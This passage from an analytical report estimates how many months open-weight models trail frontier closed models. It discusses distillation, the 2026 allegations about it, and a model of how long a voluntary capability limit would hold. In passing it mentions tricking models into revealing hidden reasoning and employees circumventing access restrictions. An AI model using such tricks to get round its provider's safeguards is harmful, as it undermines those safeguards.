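| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

The index that gives the shortest lags takes 58 per cent of its weight from short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. Kimi K3 is strongest in this kind of work. Moonshot's announcement compared it with rivals on 35 tests, of which 32 covered coding, agentic tasks or images. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The tests included no serious test of mathematics and none of cyber, biological or chemical capabilities, so the results could not show that Kimi K3 had caught up in general.

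The ECI estimates are the better guide to general ability because the index accounts for how hard each test is and how well it separates similar models. Kimi K3 also looks less exceptional on the ECI. Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

The newest estimate includes the closed models released in the autumn. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, had 337, and Amazon Ergo, the best American one, had 323. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier, so Ergo was almost six months behind, about twice as far as Kimi. This lag is within the usual range, since Raschka found that several well-known open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months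 behind at publication, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo.

For a restriction on one dangerous capability, the relevant lag is the one in that capability, which can differ from the average. Kimi K3 led all models in one public contest for designing web pages. But Epoch AI found in September that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test in which models reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

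### Models that the public cannot use

Most of these comparisons measure the lag from the date the public could first use a closed model, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after finishing its training. They also assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public could use the related Fable 5.

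The choice of starting date can change a lag by several months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February. Anthropic launched it for selected partners on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, against 160 for Fable 5. On the Progress Index, an open-weight model had overtaken Fable 5 by 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Mythos Preview would have scored about as high as Fable 5 there too, the time that open-weight developers needed was:

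- 148 days, or 4.9 months, after the public release of Fable 5
- 211 days, or 6.9 months, after selected partners received Mythos Preview
- 253 days, or 8.3 months, after Anthropic's staff received it

The last figure is the least certain, because the version staff used in February may not have been the one Anthropic launched in April.

The starting date for measuring the lag depends on the restriction. For a promise about public release, it is the day customers would otherwise have had the model, and for a limit on training or internal use, it is the day the model first existed. Open-weight developers also hold models back, if only for weeks, so a comparison of when each side first built a capability should use internal dates for both.

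In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines for Chinese models on the ECI and predicted that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.AI implied a lag of just under nine months. In the example above, it took about seven months to reach roughly Mythos Preview's level on the Progress Index. This does not refute the forecast, because Chinese models have looked weaker on the ECI, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on extended trend lines.

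Comparisons that leave out unreleased models make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, by an amount that varies over time. If the leaders delay releases because of safety concerns, the followers seem to catch up even though the leaders' best models are as far ahead as before. scaling01 suspected that this explained part of Kimi K3's apparent success.

### Whether the gap is growing

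The available trends conflict. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models since 2022 into three eras and use tests typical of each era to measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

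Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the catch-up times depend on which tests are used. R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks within 4.3 months, but it was still 12 points behind on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues selected. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025. Their method also measures how long followers take to match the first model of an era, not the newest model. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Followers can therefore match an era's first model sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one.

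In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch's estimate also rose, from three months to four, but this is only weak support for the trend. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years, and changing Epoch's rule for what counts as catching up shifts the estimate by much more than a month.

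A widening gap in AI research ability would matter more than one in most other skills. If a developer's models speed up its own research, a lead in this skill helps it extend its lead in all the others. Outsiders who depended on weaker models would then fall further behind, and the leaders could restrict capabilities for longer before anyone overtook them. It is hard to tell whether this is already happening, because the public evidence is mostly indirect.

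In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's best ECI score was rising by 25 points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.AI, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Without Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, Anthropic's figure falls to 18.1. Z.AI was also gaining faster than OpenAI, so the figures don't show closed developers in general pulling away from open ones. Anthropic's faster gains would fit the idea that its models were already speeding up its research, but ECI measures general capability, which could rise for many other reasons.

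The most direct comparison of a research skill suggests no gap. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. Better programs of this kind make experiments cheaper and faster, but writing them is only one part of research. A model can be good at it without being able to choose a promising experiment or interpret its result.

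If the gap in research ability is growing, the growth would appear first in models that the leaders use internally, which public tests miss. The gap could also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If open-weight models stayed four months behind while the leaders' pace doubled from 12 points a year to 24, the leaders' advantage would grow from 4 points to 8.

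## How open developers catch up with less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as Z.AI and MiniMax, another Chinese open-weight developer, combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In it, Anson Ho asks whether developers with so much less computing power can compete at the frontier. The release of Kimi K3 made that question harder to answer. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Moonshot, which had roughly 300 employees, released the model just after the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier."

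A large gap in computing power can amount to a fairly short gap in time. Suppose the leaders' computing power, multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, grows tenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of their computing power and equally good methods is then one year behind. To be only six months behind, it must get 3.2 times as much out of each calculation as the leaders do, and to be four months behind, 4.6 times as much. This growth rate is invented, and slower growth would make the lag longer, but followers need to make up the whole tenfold gap only if they want to draw level.

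Total spending also exaggerates the difference. Lambert and Brand point out in *Open models recap* that Chinese developers have far fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for research. They also think these developers have recently gained many more chips through smuggling, data centres abroad and domestic production.

Ho considers three ways to make up the rest: original research, reproducing the leaders' ideas, and distillation. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. If both sides become twice as efficient, the leaders still have ten times as much effective computing power.

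### Original research

Developers can find methods that get more capability from the same computing power, and DeepSeek has found several. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the working record that a model keeps of the text so far. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It does this by removing the need for a second model to estimate how well each attempt is going.

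Kimi K3 also has an unusual design. A standard language model compares each word with every earlier word, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Some of Kimi K3's layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention in which the work grows only in proportion to the length (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). According to 胡's column in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), such techniques made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. But Kimi K2 was a year old, and the leading developers' methods had also improved in that year.

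Ho doubts that followers can innovate faster than leaders. Scarcity does push followers towards risky ideas, since a failed idea wastes less computing power in a small training run. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes many experiments, which already use most of the computing budget at AI companies. Some inventions also bring bigger gains in larger training runs. The leaders also have an advantage in hiring, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. And when a follower publishes a good method, the leaders can use it.

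### Reproducing others' ideas

A follower can avoid many failed experiments by learning what worked elsewhere, whether from papers, from gossip or by hiring a rival's staff. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but came fairly close to matching it within seven months. The team's system scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, against 90 for the original.

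Reasoning models are the best-known example. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 with their own within months, some using much less computing power. Ho cites an estimate of 4 × 10^24 operations for training DeepSeek's R1 and a guess of ten times as many for o1.

But followers still have to work out the missing details and run a new training process, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to do research despite copying. The leaders also copy, perhaps faster than the followers do. Ho had heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement. He concludes that copying alone does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

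### Distillation

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because only followers have a stronger model to learn from. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next word, but today it usually covers any training on a stronger model's outputs. Outsiders can do this with a closed model by sending it questions and training on its answers.

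CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes four uses for a teacher:

- It can write new training examples.
- It can reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which the student then imitates. Many American developers hide this reasoning, but users can sometimes trick a model into showing it.
- It can remove errors and duplicates from existing data.
- It can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

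In a small project in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this and similar projects. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

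DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to pass on the abilities of its R1 model to smaller Qwen models. The table gives the results Ho compiled, as percentages of correct answers. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
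| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student scores close to R1 with fewer total parameters. R1 has 671 billion, but uses only some of them at a time. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little of it on GPQA, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Ho estimates that reaching a given GPQA score without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute, and reaching a given MATH score would take hundreds of times as much or more. The large gap between these estimates is a reason not to generalise from either test.

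The savings appear smaller across a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so distillation alone cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. In another example, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini in only about 56 per cent of direct comparisons, although the smaller model does clearly worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge.

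Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can make followers several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. At the hypothetical growth rate above, that would be about enough to explain a lag of four to six months. This doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, since better methods or more chips could have the same effect.

### Why distillation does not replace reinforcement learning

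Training a model to imitate a teacher model works best in situations the teacher's examples cover. A model that works alone for hours also has to recover from its own mistakes, and the examples may never include those mistakes. Developers therefore have the model attempt tasks itself and reward it when it succeeds.

GRPO shows how the two methods fit together. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt *i* receives a score *r*ᵢ. Its influence on training is

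*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the success gets an adjusted score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful approach more likely and the others less likely. But if all four fail, every score equals the mean, so training on that problem does not improve the model.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a success. If the model is first trained to imitate a teacher model, a process called distillation, and its success rate rises to one in ten, the chance is 81 per cent. Distillation can therefore save a great deal of computing power at the start of reinforcement learning, but the developer still needs problems, software in which the model can attempt them, and chips.

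The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that a closed model can also help later, by grading the attempts, and that this makes distillation more important as reinforcement learning grows. Lambert and Brand, who both work on open models, disagree. A large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and having a model like Fable 5 grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow. But a developer could buy a small number of grades and use them to train a cheap grader of its own, so the cost does not rule the method out.

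The best model is not always the best teacher, either. Lambert says a leading open collection of reasoning examples still relies on answers from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model. Many researchers have tried newer and stronger teachers without reliably getting better students, and nobody knows why. If this also holds for the large Chinese developers, losing access to the newest closed models would set them back less than one would expect from those models' capabilities.

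### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They mainly targeted coding, the use of software tools and reasoning. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

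Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, estimates that the Claude exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is many times the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1. But DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was less than 1 per cent, or perhaps 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which could help with particular skills but is unlikely to explain its overall progress. DeepSeek may also have trained on outputs from other models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee, also in February, that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its access restrictions to collect outputs.

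In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

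Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, mocked Kratsios's claim by writing that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The 1 July date is doubtful, since scaling01 puts Fable 5's public release on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3's. Five weeks is still too short to pretrain a model of Kimi K3's size on Fable's outputs, but a developer could use those outputs in the last stages of training. Other researchers complained that Kratsios had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

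In September, China's commerce ministry called similar allegations by US agencies groundless. It did not deny that Chinese companies distil, but described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Several Chinese developers quite likely trained on closed models' outputs on a large scale. Three American companies have reported such campaigns, and the Chinese papers in the Reuters review openly describe the practice, though on a smaller scale. How much it helped is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified the practice's role in China's AI sector.

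### Whether followers depend on the frontier

*America First*, an essay from August 2026, points out that some people who say the United States cannot slow AI development alone, because China would overtake it, also say that Chinese progress comes from copying public American models. These claims are in tension, because if the copying matters enough, slower American releases might slow AI worldwide without a treaty. The essay supports this with a rough estimate by the AI researcher Gavin Leech of what contributed to Kimi K3, but its author does not know how confident Leech is in the estimate and calls the whole argument speculative.

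Others argue more firmly that Chinese developers depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls. That forecast does not separate the two effects, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker rivals. CNAS argues that firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend the money and effort that distillation on this scale requires if it were useless. This shows that distillation is worth the money and effort, but it takes little of either compared with independent research.

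Kimi K3 did well on general tests but far worse than the leading American models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer could not collect good answers to them. That would explain the gap, but Moonshot may instead have chosen to concentrate on coding and office work. The filter explanation fits the next prominent case, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, less well. In September Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, although Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Unless Z.AI obtained access through one of them, it must have reached that level largely by other means.

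Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise thinks that stopping distillation would not massively hamper Chinese labs. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that distillation probably explained a large portion of the catching up, but he expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. By July he put the gain from distillation at a few months in a specific domain. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and finds it closer to the frontier in post-training, where distillation helps most, than in pretraining.

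Developers can also train open models on the output of other open models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects open-weight teachers to become more common as they improve. Using them makes followers less dependent on access to closed services such as Claude and GPT, but does less to reduce their dependence on the frontier. Inkling can acquire a capability that Kimi learned from Claude, but developers need another source for a capability that no open model has. Moonshot seems to recognise this limit. It argues in its technical report that if open developers keep refining base models of the same size, their models will converge with one another while the closed models pull further ahead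 (*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*).

This evidence suggests that followers depend only partly on the leaders. They save time and money by learning from the leaders, but they also have research teams and original methods, and they copy partly because it is cheaper than the alternatives. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies such as Moonshot than for large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. Restraint by the leaders would therefore probably slow outsiders without stopping them.

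### Slowing releases, internal work or publication

The leaders can slow three different things, and each affects followers in its own way.

| What the leaders slow | Effect on reproduction | Effect on distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Public releases | Followers learn later what is possible | Followers get new teachers later |
| Internal development | No effect until the leaders run out of unreleased advances | No effect until the leaders run out of unreleased models |
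| Publication of research | Followers must work out more details themselves | Almost none |

Withholding releases is the quickest way to slow followers. It also preserves the leaders' advantage, because they can keep advancing internally, and *America First* counts this as a benefit. But it does not address the danger that most concerned Amodei in September, which arises inside the companies as AI helps to build its successors. Followers also keep the answers they have already collected and can still query older models.

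If the leaders slow internal development but keep releasing finished models, their lead shrinks, because the frontier advances more slowly while followers still get new models to learn from for some months. A leader that wants to slow down without losing its lead therefore has a reason to slow its releases too. Anthropic did both in November, though it gave other reasons.

Publishing less would probably achieve the least. Outsiders reproduced o1 from limited public information, and staff who change employers take their knowledge with them. Chinese developers also build openly on one another's methods, and American secrecy would not stop them. Lambert considers this openness a great advantage over Silicon Valley, where ideas spread through private conversations. American labs have adopted several Chinese techniques, so secrecy could even hurt them if Chinese developers responded by publishing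 less themselves.

### How to measure dependence

*America First* proposes measuring what proportion of each new model from outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American ones. That proportion could be misleading. A developer might take half its fine-tuning examples from Claude and lose only a few weeks if it had to use another teacher. For judging restraint, the useful quantity is how much slower the developer would be without access:

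dependent share = 1 − (time needed with access / time needed without it)

If a developer takes four months to match a capability using closed models, and would take ten months without them, access to those models cuts the time by 60 per cent. The cut is only 20 per cent if the developer would take five months without them.

The direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside analysts can't do this for a frontier model, according to CNAS, because they lack the base model and the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments with smaller models are affordable, but their results may not apply to frontier models. CNAS also suggests studying what Chinese developers say to one another and mapping the middlemen who resell access to American models. The mapping would show how much access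 they sell and at what price.

Developers that avoid distillation could serve as a comparison. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the distillation of rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Microsoft also avoided distillation when it built MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", though it acknowledged that distillation is faster (Microsoft, 2026). Both accounts suggest that distillation saves time, but both companies are far richer than Moonshot or Z.AI, so their experience doesn't show how a small developer would manage without it.

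Delays between finishing a model and releasing it may provide better evidence of how much followers depend on access to the leaders' models. When a company withholds a finished model for months, researchers could check whether followers reach the same capability a fixed time after the model was finished or a fixed time after its public release. Followers probably depend heavily on access if the gap is consistent when measured from release, and probably don't if it is consistent when measured from completion. The comparison would need many models, and the leaders would have to disclose when they finished training each one.

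## How long a fixed limit would hold if outsiders kept working

If the leading developers stopped at a fixed level of capability, outsiders would gain on them every month but would have no new advances from them to copy. A simple model illustrates how these two effects combine. Its inputs are rough, and it is not a published forecast.

### A model of followers

Let *F* be the frontier's level of capability and *G* the outsiders' level. While the outsiders are behind, they improve at the rate

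*a* + *k*(*F* − *G*)

where *a* is the progress they make independently and *k* is how fast copying closes the gap. The further behind they are, the more they can copy. Once they draw level, they have nothing left to copy and continue at speed *a*.

Before the limit, the frontier advances at a steady speed *g*. The gap settles at (*g* − *a*)/*k*, the size at which the outsiders also improve at speed *g*. If *s* = *a*/*g* is the independent share of their progress, this gap corresponds to a lag of *L* = (1 − *s*)/*k*. After the frontier has stopped for *t* months, the remaining gap, in months of former frontier progress, is

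(e^(−*kt*) − *s*)/*k*

It reaches zero when e^(−*kt*) = *s*, so the outsiders pass the limit after

*L* × ln(1/*s*) / (1 − *s*)

The table uses a lag of four months, the average Epoch AI found for early 2026. The last column shows how far past the limit outsiders would be two years after the frontier stopped, measured in months of progress at the frontier's former speed.

| Independent share *s* | Months until outsiders pass the limit | Progress beyond it after two years |
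|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 15.6 months |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 months |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 4.2 months |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 months |
| 0 | Never | None |

Nobody has measured *s*, which is one minus the dependent share defined above. A developer that would need ten months without access to closed models, instead of four with it, has an *s* of 0.4 and passes the limit after about six months. The evidence that followers depend only partly on the leaders suggests that *s* is well above zero.

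The independent share, *s*, has little effect on how soon outsiders pass the limit. Even if three quarters of their progress depends on the leaders (*s* = 0.25), they pass it in just over seven months. The share has a much larger effect on how fast they progress afterwards. For example, if the frontier would have reached a capability six months after the stop, outsiders would have had it after ten months without the limit. With the limit, they have it after 17.5 months if *s* is 0.5, and after more than 31 if *s* is 0.25. A limit therefore does little to delay capabilities just below it, but it can delay those well above it by years.

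A stop also shrinks the leaders' advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the takeover threat from open-weight models would be limited if the big companies had their own systems under control, because closed models are about six months ahead and could warn people and help them prepare. This reasoning assumes that closed models keep advancing. In the model, with *s* at 0.25, four months without progress at the frontier shrinks a four-month lead to 1.2 months.

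### Which assumptions are doubtful

The model assumes that the frontier advances at a constant speed, but the evidence is against this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Newer data suggest a further acceleration. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of this figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

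A limit can last longer if progress at the frontier speeds up. Suppose the frontier's speed doubles while *a* and *k* stay the same. An independent share of 0.5 falls to 0.25, the lag grows from four months to six, and a stop then holds for 11 months instead of 5.5. But if the outsiders' own research speeds up by the same factor, the independent share does not change.

Several other assumptions could be wrong:

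- The outsiders' independent speed may rise during a stop. Researchers who dislike the limit could leave for companies that have not accepted it, and chips that the leaders no longer need for training could become cheaper to rent.
- Copying may not slow down smoothly as the gap closes. Followers could finish quickly if one good teacher model is enough, or get stuck if the last part of the gap depends on methods that a model's answers don't reveal.
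- Four months may be the wrong lag. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview gave 8.3 months in the earlier example. With that lag, a limit holds for 11.5 months if *s* is 0.5 and for more than 15 if *s* is 0.25.
- The leaders may keep improving their methods even though they have stopped training stronger models.

Some of the limits under discussion would allow the last possibility. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would still have a reason to look for better algorithms. They would accumulate unused methods that others could steal or learn through leaks.

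The stock could become large. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and the leaders hold to a limit for two years, their methods would get 36 times as much out of each operation. An outsider with a tenth of the computing power used to train the last permitted model could use those methods to train a model with 3.6 times as much effective compute as that one, and so would pass the limit with its first successful training run.

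Larsen and his co-authors still favour the proposal. They think a build-up of unused progress makes a limit harmful only if the later burst outweighs the time gained, and that developers may avoid the burst by lifting the limit gradually. They would prefer to limit algorithmic research as well, though this is harder to check because research on small models leaves fewer traces than a large training run.

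Anthropic seems to think that such knowledge would help its competitors. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

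### Why the same capability gets cheaper

The follower model treats the outsiders' progress as a single number. Part of it comes from the falling cost of reaching any given level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale and used it to estimate how much less training compute a given capability needs each year. They found that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a developer has 1/*r* of the compute that a capability first required, and efficiency rises by a factor *e* each year, the developer can reach that capability after

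ln(*r*) / ln(*e*)

years. The table shows how much depends on the rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | With a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

These times are longer than those in the follower model because the calculation assumes that the developer's computing power stays constant and leaves out the help that followers get from a stronger model. A developer that also doubled its computing power every year would cover a tenfold gap in 11 months at the sixfold rate.

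The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that almost all the evidence suggests the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But it also reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

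Individual models show why the estimates vary so much. The figures below are Epoch AI's, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
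| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Better methods could not plausibly have reduced compute that much in six months, so Grok 4 probably used much more than it needed. A comparison that starts from such a model overstates how fast efficiency rises among the best developers.

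Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is another source of distortion, and it matters more for a voluntary limit. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of the compute, but the estimate of a follower's training compute leaves out the compute another company used to build a model whose outputs the follower trained on. To the extent that followers rely on distillation, such comparisons overstate how efficiently they could advance on their own. Distillation could still help them reach the limit, but not exceed it.

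The leading companies have also produced many of the ideas behind the general gain in efficiency. Epoch AI notes that the modern form of the language model, scaling laws (which predict how performance grows with compute) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. If those companies stopped their research as well as their training, efficiency would probably rise more slowly than sixfold a year. It would still rise, because Chinese developers publish many of their own methods.

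### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs do not by themselves let small developers overtake large ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as the investment it requires falls. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, so the largest investors advance too.

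An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget of *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, which yields a performance of *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Better chips raise *f*ₕ, and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4 times a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of a given capability each year to less than an eighth of what it was the year before.

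The access effect can be strong. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021, it cost about $5.

Pilz and his co-authors imagine three kinds of developer. A large investor reaches a capability first. A medium-sized company reaches it after further gains in efficiency, and finally an individual can train a model that has it. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the others lack. In practice, its lead may even grow, since the largest companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep more of their discoveries to themselves than they used to.

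This pattern changes when performance has a ceiling, because the performance effect fades while the access effect continues. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra investment hardly improves them and small developers have caught up.

A voluntary limit applies only to the developers who accept it. The leaders who do so give up the performance effect, while everyone else still benefits from both effects. Copying the restricted capability takes less money each year, so more developers can reach the limit, and those who haven't accepted it are free to go further. Pilz and his co-authors point out that the leaders keep one advantage. They have more chips, so they can run more copies of an equally good model, including for defence.

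### Why compute thresholds weaken

Governments have tended to define powerful models by their training compute because it is easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold stops covering a capability once developers can reach it with less compute than the threshold. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations and efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer can reach it with 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

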